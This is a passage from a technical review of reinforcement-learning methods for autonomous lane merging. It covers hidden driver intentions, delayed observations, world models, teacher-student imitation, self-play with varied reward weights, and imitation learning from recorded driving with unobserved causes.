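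An ablation, which removes one component at a time, could separate the effects of the classifier and the safety controller. Tabrizian and colleagues ran one, but they present its results as training curves, and their table of test results includes only the baseline and the full system. The nine percentage points therefore reflect the combined effect of both components.

The classifier also learned from true driver types, which a real car would not have. The simulator supplied the correct label for every driver in the 1,000 simulated episodes used for training. Tabrizian and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving the car access to other drivers' types during training. Their two driving networks never receive the true types, but their system still depends on them through the classifier. On a real road, somebody would have to label recorded drivers without being able to check the labels.

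The two types were also easy to tell apart. Aggressive drivers had a preferred time gap of 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, and cooperative drivers 0.6 to 1.8 seconds according to the paper's parameter table (its text gives 0.8 as the upper limit). With the table's ranges, classifying every driver with a preferred gap below 0.7 seconds as aggressive would be right about 96% of the time, if the gap could be measured exactly. The classifier's accuracy was 96.34%. Aggressive drivers also had higher top speeds. So the policy's inputs didn't include the driver type, but it could mostly be inferred from the visible scene. "Cooperative" here describes a driver's speed and following distance, whereas Bouton and colleagues use it to describe whether the driver will make room.

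Newer studies report even larger gains, but it is just as hard to tell what caused them. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) infers a hidden context from the behaviour of nearby cars and uses it to coordinate merges. In dense traffic, its success rate was 66% higher and its crash rate 56% lower than those of the best competing method. The framework also predicts how others will respond to each action and estimates the resulting risk, so the gains cannot be credited to the inference alone. In *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025), a policy that received only current measurements succeeded in 47.6% of lane changes. Adding both images and predictions of other cars' motion raised this to 87.8%, but the images may account for some of the increase.

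### Delay and the list of past actions

Tabrizian and colleagues also studied delay. Their car receives information about other vehicles by radio, and lost messages delay that information. They cite an estimate that losing half of all messages causes an average delay of 0.3 seconds. At the average traffic speed of 12 m/s, a position reading that is one second old is off by 12 metres.

Delay breaks the Markov property, but designers can repair it exactly. Suppose the underlying state is Markov and every reading is $k$ steps old, so that the car receives $s_{t-k}$ at time $t$. The next reading, $s_{t-k+1}$, depends on $s_{t-k}$ and on $a_{t-k}$, the action the car took at that step. The current reading does not include that action, so the car's past actions would help predict the next reading.

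For example, two cars might each receive a one-second-old reading of their own speed, 12 m/s. One has since accelerated at 2 m/s², and the other has braked at 4 m/s². They are now 3 metres apart and their speeds differ by 6 m/s, but a memoryless policy has to treat them identically.

The remedy is to add the last $k$ actions to the state:

$$I_t = (s_{t-k},\, a_{t-k},\, a_{t-k+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1})$$

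When the car takes its next action, the list drops $a_{t-k}$, adds $a_t$ and replaces the old reading with $s_{t-k+1}$. Only the new reading involves chance, and its probability is

$$\Pr(s_{t-k+1} \mid I_t, a_t, \text{everything earlier}) = T(s_{t-k},\, a_{t-k},\, s_{t-k+1})$$

Everything on the right except the new reading is already in the list, so nothing earlier improves the prediction, and the enlarged problem is an MDP again. The car still doesn't know exactly where the others are now, but the list contains all the available information about their positions.

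This argument requires delay to be the only defect, and the delay to be constant. If drivers have hidden types, $s_{t-k}$ is already incomplete, and a list of the car's own actions does not show how other drivers tend to respond. Tabrizian and colleagues use the classifier's estimate to supply that missing information. Lost messages could also make the delay vary.

They trained and tested the full system at five delays:

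| Delay | Success with past actions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 93.84% | 78.94% |
| 2 s | 86.36% | 82.17% |
| 3 s | 81.26% | 79.19% |
| 10 s | 61.93% | 64.39% |
| 15 s | 59.56% | 56.97% |

Including past actions clearly helps when the delay is one second. At longer delays, the differences are no larger than the variation that Tabrizian and colleagues report. Restoring the Markov property makes the best use of an old reading, but it cannot recover what other drivers have done since. The safety controller also uses the old reading without correcting for its age, and Tabrizian and colleagues think this is the main reason collisions rise.

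The bottom row is a useful baseline for the others. In 15 seconds, a car at 12 m/s would travel 180 metres, which is longer than the simulated main road. By then the policy's information about other cars is almost worthless, but the policy still succeeds in nearly 60% of runs. More than half of these merges apparently require very little knowledge of the surrounding traffic.

### Stacked observations

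The simplest form of memory is a stack of the last few observations, which needs no labelled driver types. In *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021) argued that a policy given such a stack could learn by itself what Bouton and colleagues calculated with a separate filter.

In the simulated merge, cooperative drivers brake when the merging car nears the conflict zone, and the others ignore it. A conventional planner handles safety by taking a gap only if the merge would be safe even with the nearest driver accelerating hard to close it. When no gap is safe yet, the learned policy chooses whether to press on, hold speed or slow down early. Memory therefore cannot change the number of collisions, which is zero throughout, but it can change how long the merge takes and how sharply the car brakes.

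Kamran and colleagues trained policies with histories of different lengths:

| History | Average time | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 15.9 s | 7.45 |
| 0.6 s | 15.9 s | 1.63 |
| 1.2 s | 15.3 s | 1.08 |
| 2.4 s | 14.1 s | 1.08 |
| 3.0 s | 13.5 s | 2.16 |
| 3.6 s | 12.9 s | 2.19 |

Discomfort, measured by sudden changes in acceleration, falls by more than three quarters with only 0.6 seconds of history, while the average time stays the same. The observations contain other cars' distances and speeds but not their accelerations, so part of this early benefit may come from seeing who is braking, which a better sensor reading would also show. Longer histories make the merge faster, which fits Kamran and colleagues' explanation that the policy needs time to identify cooperative drivers. They chose 2.4 seconds as the best compromise because policies with more history drove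 faster but less smoothly.

The table doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the small differences may mean little. The overall pattern is still good evidence that a few seconds of memory help in this merge, since the safety planner and the driving task are the same in every row. However, the simulated drivers' types are easy to infer. Any simulated driver who brakes as the car approaches is probably cooperative, whereas a real driver may brake for a lorry ahead and then close the gap again.

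A policy with memory can also learn to predict the hidden variables while it learns to drive. In *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, Li, Isele and colleagues (2023) trained a network to drive through simulated intersections and to predict whether each driver was conservative or aggressive and whether that driver would yield. This pushes the network to remember differences between drivers that it might otherwise discard. With two more prediction tasks, the method completed more runs and crashed less often than the alternatives they tested. Training the network to predict driver type and yielding again requires labels.

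### World models

A world model is a network that learns to predict what the car will observe next. It can serve as a memory and also as a private simulator in which to practise. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, use one that keeps a summary in two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, e_t)$$

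The recurrent part of the summary, $h_t$, carries information from the past. The model uses it to predict the rest of the summary, $\hat z_t$, then corrects this prediction to $z_t$ when the new observation $e_t$ arrives. A belief update also predicts and then corrects. Unlike the probabilities in a belief, though, the numbers in $h_t$ and $z_t$ have no assigned meaning, so nobody can look at them and read off the probability that a driver will yield.

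To improve the policy, the program starts from a real situation and predicts the next 15 steps without new observations to correct it. The policy therefore needs much less driving to learn. In a simulator with mixed straight and curved roads, the policy of Li, Cao and colleagues scored nearly 200 after 80,000 interactions. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, was still below 150 after 300,000 interactions with the same observations.

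We cannot tell from this result how much the memory contributed, because the world-model policy also had imagined practice, and its model learned during training to output the car's lane position and the positions and relative speeds of up to three nearby vehicles. The model was not trained to output those drivers' intentions, and its camera faced forwards, so in a merge it would not show the driver behind the gap.

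In their later Dreamer-SAC study, Li and colleagues found that short imagined sequences worked better than long ones, because the model's errors accumulate with every step. This could be a particular problem for merging, because a wrong prediction about whether a driver will yield affects every later step in the sequence. The policy would then be training on behaviour that differs from the real driver's.

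*Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested cars that could send each other the summaries of the scene learned by their world models. Sharing these summaries helped the cars cope with hidden parts of the road. When they also shared the waypoints they planned to follow, performance improved by about 100% compared with sharing summaries alone, which suggests that a learned summary can leave out important information about where other drivers intend to go. Human drivers don't transmit their waypoints, so a car in ordinary traffic would have to infer them.

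### Teachers that see too much

In simulation, a designer can train a teacher policy with information that a real car would not have. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only realistic observations. This is often easier than training the student by trial and error, particularly when its input is camera images.

The difficulty is that the teacher may act on facts the student cannot infer. *RAIL* (2026) calls the result an "irreducible imitation gap". A student that learns to match the teacher's choices as closely as possible ends up with an average over the hidden states behind its observation:

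$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid o)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

In the worked merge, where 70% of drivers yield, a teacher that sees intentions merges when the other driver will yield and gives up otherwise. Its value is 7 per attempt. A student that imitates it but sees only the scene learns to merge at random 70% of the time. It crashes in 21% of attempts, and its value is $0.7 \times (-23) = -16.1$. If the student always takes the teacher's most common action, it merges every time and its value is −23. Without a teacher, it could have learned to give up, which has a value of 0.

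Adding memory to the student may not be enough. The teacher never nudges, because it already has the information a nudge would reveal, so the student has no nudges to copy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises that in such cases the student must learn its own robust response or receive additional sensors. One way to learn that response is to train the student further on the real reward after the copying stage.

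The other remedy is to restrict the teacher. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested this in the CARLA simulator with a rule-based teacher that had previously known the exact position and motion of every road user. They removed road users outside the student's camera view from the teacher's inputs. They also made the teacher slow down at night and in heavy rain, brake near visible hazards without relying on precise speeds, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning.

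The restricted teacher drove as well as the original, but it was a much better example to copy. With the same student network and amount of data, the student's driving score, averaged over three training runs, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a set of long routes but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of short routes. (The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.) Nguyen and colleagues changed what the teacher knew about visibility and motion, not about other drivers' intentions, but the same reasoning should apply to those. *RAIL* proposes a more general restriction, under which the teacher can use only information that the student's observations also contain.

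Some teachers with supposedly full information cannot observe other drivers' intentions either. The teacher in *OPTED* (2026) receives its own motion, the positions and velocities of surrounding road users, and a map of nearby roads. Its student therefore doesn't have to imitate actions that depend on hidden intentions, but it also can't learn from this teacher how to act when a driver's intention is known.

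### Masked cars and misplaced confidence

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) examined how much a teacher should influence a student as observations get worse. The task was highway driving among other cars, with the positions and speeds of the four nearest as input. Haklidir added noise to the readings and hid each car with a probability of 10%, 25% or 50% at every step. The score combined speed, lane-keeping and a penalty for collisions.

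The plain agent received only the latest observation and had no teacher. The guided students received three observations and trained on both the reward and the teacher's advice. A weight $\lambda$ set how strongly the advice influenced the student.

| Method | 10% hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 |
| Teacher, constant $\lambda$ of 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 |
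| Teacher, constant $\lambda$ of 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 |
| Teacher, $\lambda$ based on uncertainty | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 |
| Teacher, $\lambda$ reduced on a fixed schedule | not tested | not tested | 116.5 |

The plain agent's score fell by 45% from the mildest condition to the most severe. Part of its disadvantage came from not seeing past observations. In the middle condition, the uncertainty-based method scored 108.7 with one observation, 126.6 with three, and 121.9 with five.

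Haklidir's main idea was to strengthen the teacher's influence whenever the student was uncertain. Five networks each predicted the student's next observation, and the program treated differences among their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. This method failed when half of the cars were hidden, which was when the teacher's help mattered most. The predictions soon converged, so the teacher's influence dropped to its minimum after about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A simple schedule that steadily reduced $\lambda$ did better.

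The networks' predictions agreed because they all predicted only what the student could observe. A hidden car appears as zeros in both the input and the target output, so the networks can predict those zeros without any information about the car. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness" and suggests making the networks predict the full state instead, but has not tested that.

The same problem would arise with hidden intentions. If 70% of drivers on a road yield, five networks trained there could all predict the same average response from the driver behind the gap. Their agreement would show that they had seen enough traffic to learn the average, but it would not indicate whether that driver will yield. Predicting Haklidir's full state would not help, since it consists of positions and velocities.

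The scores are uncertain. In the severe condition, they are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. In the milder conditions, all but one method had a single run. With half the cars hidden, the uncertainty-based method scored 98.8 in one run and 134.0 in another with the same settings and seed. Most of the differences between methods in the table are smaller than this 35.2-point gap.

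Haklidir also hid cars independently at each step, which makes memory unusually effective. Even when every car has a 50% chance of being hidden, the student misses a particular car in all three of its observations only one time in eight. But a lorry can hide a motorcycle for several seconds, and then three recent observations are no better than one. Haklidir acknowledges that masking cars independently creates no lasting hidden state and is closer to noise.

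### Simulated drivers who follow formulas

The other cars in the merging experiments of Bouton, Tabrizian and Kamran and their colleagues all follow some version of the Intelligent Driver Model. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names rule-based surrounding traffic as the major drawback of several earlier driving studies. Rule-based traffic makes experiments repeatable and provides the true driver type needed for a fair comparison, but a policy can also learn the rules the other cars follow. In the merge of Bouton and colleagues, for example, it can exploit the yielding rule by speeding up until the other driver gives way, while some human drivers would respond by closing the gap.

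Real data can make these simulations look more realistic than they are. Tabrizian and colleagues took their traffic volumes and desired top speeds from recordings of US Highway 101, but used a formula to decide how each driver reacted to the merging car. The 99.90% success rate was therefore achieved in realistic traffic volumes but with artificial driver reactions. Tabrizian and colleagues leave unfamiliar driving styles and real-world tests to future work.

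Neither study reports a test with a driver mix unlike the one used in training. Bouton and colleagues drew cooperation levels evenly from 0 to 1, and Tabrizian and colleagues made half of their drivers aggressive. Kamran and colleagues tested their policy with 10% to 70% cooperative drivers and at different average traffic speeds, and it had the best combination of speed and comfort in every case. However, its training had covered shares from 0% to 100% and a similar range of speeds, and each driver still either braked for the car or ignored it. Training against other learning agents is one way to get more varied reactions.

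A policy that succeeds in one simulated setting may not succeed in another. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) moved a policy from simulated intersections to a simulated highway merge without retraining. The policy that controlled the car directly failed completely because the commands it had learned did not suit the new road layout. Two systems that used a conventional planner to control the car succeeded in 83.3% and 87.8% of the hardest merges. One of them also used speed suggestions from the learned policy, and what that policy had learned at intersections sometimes made it harder for the planner to find a good moment to merge.

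## Policies trained by self-play among varied drivers

Simulated drivers who follow formulas may differ from one another, but none of them changes its rule during training. If the other drivers are learning too, the Markov decision process fails in a second way, even for a car that can see everything. Consider a ramp car and the driver behind the gap. The ramp car's transition probabilities average over what that driver might do:

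$$T_1(s,a_1,s') = \sum_{a_2} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$$

Here $a_1$ is the ramp car's action, $a_2$ the other driver's action, $\pi_2$ the other driver's policy, and $P$ the probability that the two actions together lead to state $s'$. A driver who reacts by a fixed rule causes no difficulty, because $\pi_2$ and therefore $T_1$ stay the same. When the driver learns, both change, although the road and the cars look the same. In the worked merge, a rise in the share of yielding drivers from 90% to 92% reversed the best policy. Learning drivers can cause such a shift themselves, and the ramp car's earlier experience then no longer matches how they behave.

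Yan and Liu (2026) warn in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a car may drive riskily or too cautiously if it treats other learning vehicles as part of a fixed environment. The guarantee behind policy gradients also no longer holds, because the other drivers' policies change as they learn.

The standard model for several interacting drivers is the partially observable Markov game. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as having one true state and several drivers, each with their own observations, actions and rewards. The drivers act at the same time, and the next state depends on all of their actions. With only one driver, the game is a POMDP, and if that driver also sees the full state, it is an MDP.

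A game usually has no single best policy, because the best choice for one driver depends on what the others do. The closest thing to a solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no driver can do better by changing only their own. A merge can have at least two equilibria, one where the driver on the ramp goes first and one where the other driver does.

In self-play, the simulated cars run the policy being trained or earlier versions of it, so each improvement in the policy also changes the traffic it trains in.

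### An early result in a zipper merge

In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2019) simulated a zipper merge, where some cars on the left need to move right while cars on the right need to move left. Every car had a randomly chosen destination that the others could not see. The policy controlled acceleration, steering and turn signals. Its input was an overhead picture of the scene, with the positions, speeds, accelerations and turn signals of the eight nearest vehicles. The input covered only two frames, or 0.2 seconds, so it included almost no history.

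Training had three stages. The first used only rule-based cars, which followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes when a gap was large enough. In the second, 30% of the cars were rule-based, 30% ran the policy from the first stage, and 40% ran the current policy. The third added cars running the policy from the second stage and cut the share of rule-based cars to 10%.

Tang tested each policy in 250 runs per type of traffic. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets:

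| Driver tested | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half first-stage cars | Third-stage training traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8% (0.8%) | not reported | not reported |
| First stage | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | not reported |
| Second stage | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | not reported |
| Third stage | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

The two figures in Tang's headline result, a rise from 63% to over 98%, come from different traffic. The final policy scored 98.2% among cars that mostly ran it or its predecessors. Among rule-based drivers, it did no better than the first-stage policy, which had never trained by self-play, and it crashed more often than the rule-based driver it replaced.

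The middle column is better evidence for self-play. The first-stage policy had learned to exploit the habits of rule-based drivers, and its collision rate tripled when cars with other habits replaced half of them. The same change barely affected the third-stage policy.

### Giving each driver different aims

Tang's traffic varied because it contained older versions of the policy, but those versions had all trained on the same reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, made the drivers want different things, using a method called reward conditioning. It works as follows:

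1. At the start of a run, the simulator draws a set of reward weights for each driver. The weights set how much that driver minds collisions, discomfort, red lights or drifting out of lane.
2. At every step, each driver receives a view of the scene and their own weights, but not the weights or destinations of the others.
3. One network computes an action for every driver from these inputs.
4. The simulator rewards each driver according to that driver's own weights.
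5. The learning algorithm updates the network using everyone's experience.
6. After training, the designer chooses one set of weights for the car to use.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a collision at speed $v$ (in m/s) carries a penalty of $C(1+0.1v)$, where $C$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each driver, and reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. At 5 m/s, a driver with $C = 0.9$ loses 1.35 in a collision, more than it earns from five waypoints. A driver with $C = 0.05$ loses 0.075, less than a third of what it earns from one. Counting only these two terms, about one driver in six would come out ahead by crashing at that speed to reach one more waypoint.

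A driver in the next lane can't tell the two drivers apart until they act, which makes the weights a hidden driving style that lasts for the whole run. Intentions arise from the weights, the destination and the surrounding traffic, so nobody has to write a rule for yielding or label drivers as aggressive.

### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a simulator, Gigaflow, that runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. In under ten days on one eight-GPU machine, their policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At their quoted price of under $5 per million km, the computing would cost less than $8,000.

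The policy has no memory. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise and missing information, but not their accelerations. If a driver refused to yield a few seconds ago, the policy can use that only through its effect on where the cars are now. It therefore has to choose actions that work reasonably well across the whole range of hidden weights.

In a merging test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, and every car ran the same policy. After a billion training steps (counting each car's steps separately), only the cars on the right got past. After 5 billion, some cars could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. Even at 10 billion, merging from the left was unreliable. The full training run lasted over a trillion steps.

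Without further training, the policy beat specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who did not react, and two to other vehicles breaking traffic-light rules. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault.

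These are strong results for a memoryless policy that had never seen human driving. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, but the other vehicles then follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, and each scenario lasts at most 14 seconds. The tests therefore show that the policy can handle unfamiliar rule-based drivers on real road layouts, but not how it would negotiate with a person who might refuse to yield. The study's best-known figure, 3 million km between incidents, comes from traffic in which all the cars ran the same policy.

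Later systems extend the method. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a teacher with random reward weights and then a student that drives from simplified camera-like images. After they adapted its vision to real images, the student scored 38.5 on a photorealistic benchmark, against 38.1 for the best comparison system trained on human driving. The truck developer Plus also says it trains by self-play, and *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on its website, gives the example of an on-ramp driver who "hesitates, then darts".

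### Right of way without traffic rules

Sisask and colleagues wanted a policy that could eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained two networks on a map of the city, one with a recurrent memory and one that acted on the current scene alone. Both were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and trained on far less driving. The recurrent network collided in 4.3% of Waymax scenarios and the other in 2.2%, compared with 0.4% for Gigaflow.

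The network with memory did worse, but this is not evidence against memory, because the two networks also processed the scene differently and had different amounts of training. The network with memory trained on 630 simulated years of driving, compared with 57 for the memoryless one.

The most informative test for merging had 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes, the main-road car yielded, even though the yield line was on the side road. Hiding that line from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid collisions using the cars' positions and speeds, but had not learned the rule that human drivers use.

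This happened because Sisask and colleagues did not penalize crossing a yield line in training. In 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they reviewed, the policy exploited a gap in the reward by driving around the stop line at a red light in the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty for crossing it.

Drivers with a hidden collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. Such a pair was therefore about four times as likely to collide as a pair without one. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference, so even a driver strongly motivated to avoid crashes could apparently do only so much to prevent one.

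### Drivers rewarded for causing uncertainty

Random weights produce many kinds of driver, but not necessarily the ones a policy handles worst. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt et al., 2026) therefore rewards half the drivers for confusing their neighbours. It measures uncertainty as HyPlan does, by how much repeated runs of the network disagree. Each of these probing drivers earns a reward when the uncertainty of the three nearest cars rises. As the other drivers learn to cope, the probing drivers have to find new ways to confuse them. The policy has a recurrent memory.

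Marvi and colleagues trained on scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested on new Waymo scenes and two other datasets. The main score is meant to be the share of runs in which a car reaches its goal without a collision:

| Training | Waymo | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 99.3% | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Half the drivers probing | 99.4% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| Random reward weights | 94.7% | 91.8% | 69.4% |

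The gains on unfamiliar datasets are encouraging but don't show that the policy became safer. With probing, the collision rate rose slightly on Waymo and Argoverse 2 and barely changed on nuPlan. The scores are also hard to interpret. On nuPlan, the paper reports a 99.1% score and a 9.5% collision rate, which can't both be percentages of the same runs if a collision rules out success.

The last row shows that reward conditioning can reduce performance. Marvi and colleagues call this loss a "diversity tax", because one network has to learn to drive with many conflicting aims. They used only 1.5 billion training steps and a network about an eighth the size of Gigaflow's, so the loss may shrink with more training and a larger network. Gigaflow outperformed specialised systems despite using random reward weights.

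### Policies that never stop yielding

The policy that Wei and colleagues started with was too cautious. It had a recurrent memory and had already trained for 100 billion steps with reward conditioning. They tested it on 1,000 highly interactive tasks in eight kinds of traffic, including rule-based drivers, replayed human driving and drivers with cautious or aggressive weights. It ran out of time in 23% of runs, usually because it kept yielding or got stuck in a deadlock, and caused a collision in just under 4%.

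Another billion steps of ordinary self-play raised the overall score only from 58.5 to 58.7 out of 100. Wei and colleagues used the same budget to retry failures. Their program goes back to a point before a failure and runs the scene again with five sets of reward weights, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car completes the task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident as a result. It then repeats the successful retry with fresh random choices and, if that works too, trains the policy to drive that way under its normal reward weights.

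This raised the score to 66.6 and fixed 46% of the timeouts, compared with 5% for continued self-play. The share of runs with an at-fault collision fell from 3.8% to 2.6%, but it fell more with continued self-play, to 2.2%.

Giving the original policy aggressive weights raised its score even more, to 69.9, but increased at-fault collisions to 4.4%. With the same weights, the retrained policy scored 73.6 and caused collisions in 1.9% of runs. So part of the problem was knowing when to be assertive. Better information about other drivers might have helped, but in 41% of its searches the program found an acceptable retry without giving the car more information.

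### Forced merges as a potential game

Self-play need not settle down. A change that helps one driver can make another change its policy, which then makes the first change again. Yan and Liu avoid this with a Markov potential game, in which one shared function $\Phi$ tracks every driver's gains. If only driver $i$ changes policy, which takes the full set of policies from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

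$$\Phi(\theta') - \Phi(\theta) = J_i(\theta') - J_i(\theta)$$

where $J_i$ is that driver's expected total reward. Whenever one driver improves their own result, $\Phi$ rises by the same amount. All the drivers are in effect climbing the same hill, and under suitable conditions gradient learning converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Yan and Liu prove that a driving game has this property if each driver's reward combines two kinds of term. Terms of the first kind, such as comfort or keeping to a desired speed, depend only on the driver's own car. Terms of the second kind concern pairs of cars and must be equal for both drivers, as with a shared collision penalty. Gigaflow's random weights would generally violate this equality, since two drivers' rewards may weight the same near-miss differently.

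They tested the method in a merge with nine cars, all of which wanted to travel at 15 m/s. The policy acts on the current scene without memory. They compared it with a policy trained alone among rule-based drivers, averaging over five training runs:

| Traffic in the test | Collisions, trained together | Collisions, trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cars running the jointly trained policy | 0% | 0% |
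| Rule-based drivers | 0% | 0% |
| Cars at constant speed | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Recorded motorway traffic | 0% | 3.6% |

The constant-speed cars represent distracted or uncooperative drivers, and joint training made no difference to safety among them. It did improve safety in 100 merges based on recordings of Interstate 80 in California, where the jointly trained car had no collisions and neither did the human drivers. In one merge, the human driver aimed for a gap, met a driver who refused to yield, and had to drop back to the next gap. The trained car took the later gap from the start. The recorded cars presumably replayed their original movements, so the test could not show whether a different approach would have persuaded the driver to yield.

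### Conventions that people may not share

The main objection to self-play is that the other drivers are not people. Suppose a ramp car and a main-road car reach a merge together. If one goes and the other waits, the first earns 10 and the second 8. If both wait, they earn nothing, and if both go, they collide and each loses 100. "The ramp car goes first" and "the main-road car goes first" are both Nash equilibria, with the same total reward. Self-play may settle on either, and copies of the resulting policy won't collide with each other in testing. But if the policy learns that the ramp car goes first, it will collide when it merges from a ramp and meets a main-road driver who follows the other convention.

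The side-road scenes in Tartu come close to an actual example. The policy was perfectly safe among copies of itself, even though it gave priority to the wrong car more than half the time. On a real road it might still brake once it saw that the other driver was not slowing, but it would have less time. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) call divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads, and they propose a remedy in their paper *SPACER*.

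Reward conditioning partly solves this problem. A policy trained among drivers who run red lights, and a few who drive against traffic, has an incentive not to rely completely on any convention. But all those drivers share one network, so they may accept different levels of risk but still interpret the same movement in the same way. A person who brakes slightly may be offering a gap or only checking a mirror, and nothing in training requires the simulated drivers to use slight braking as people do.

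### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Chang and colleagues keep self-play but penalise the policy for departing from a model of human driving. They first train a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to predict recorded drivers. The policy then maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The first term is the usual objective for reaching goals and avoiding collisions. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. An extra reward for actions that are likely under the reference model had little effect.

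They scored realism by comparing simulated speeds, interactions and positions on the road with recorded ones. They also measured the distance between each recorded path and the closest simulated one:

| Method | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with an earlier form of anchoring | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| Self-play with the new anchoring | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
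| Best imitation model | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

Anchoring made the cars move more like people, and a rough model of human driving was enough. A policy anchored to a reference model with a realism score of 0.64 scored 0.73. But the realism score measures resemblance to recordings, including their errors. Chang and colleagues show a car that loses points for driving safely straight on because the recorded driver turned into a car park.

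The score also provides little information about hidden intentions. The reference model receives the whole scene and everyone's past actions, while the policy receives only its current local view, with no history. The policy therefore cannot copy changes in how people treat a driver after an earlier refusal, even though the reference model can represent them.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue in their title that *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to define yielding at a stop line in a reward, so they see this combination as a way to teach it.

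Wei and colleagues tested a related method, SPICED, by adding a human anchor to their existing policy for the last billion training steps. Anchoring and continued self-play both averaged 58.7 on the interactive tasks. On randomly chosen tasks, anchoring averaged 69.9 and continued self-play 68.2. Among replayed human drivers, anchoring scored about two points higher than continued self-play on the interactive tasks but three points lower on the random ones. Replayed drivers cannot respond to the car, so a policy gains nothing in that test from having learned how people settle who goes first.

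## Policies learned from recorded driving with missing causes

Recorded driving avoids the main weakness of self-play, because the drivers in it are people. Imitation learning uses such recordings to train a policy to act as the recorded driver did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the recordings are pairs of an observation $o_t$ and the driver's action $a_t$, and training looks for the policy with the smallest average error:

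$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big(\pi_\theta(o_t)-a_t\big)^2$$

The recordings contain no rewards, so the designer has to assume that the driver drove well. The designer also has to assume that $o_t$ includes whatever the driver reacted to. A driver at a merge may react to a wave or a flash of headlights, which a log of positions and speeds doesn't include.

### Tail lights missing from drone footage

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of highway footage filmed by drones. From this footage, an imitator can learn how drivers accelerate given the positions and speeds of their own car and the car in front. But drivers also watch the tail lights of the car in front, which the footage does not show.

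Suppose the light is on in 100 of 1,000 recorded moments, the driver brakes in exactly those 100, and nothing in the footage predicts which moments they are. An imitator that brakes at random 10% of the time matches the driver's overall braking rate. But only about 10 of its 100 braking moments coincide with the light, so it misses about 90 of the moments when it should brake and brakes about 90 times when the light is off. It agrees with the driver about 82% of the time. A policy that never brakes agrees 90% of the time, so agreement with the recordings is a poor guide to safety here. If the network outputs a braking force and minimises the squared error above, it brakes constantly at a tenth of the driver's force.

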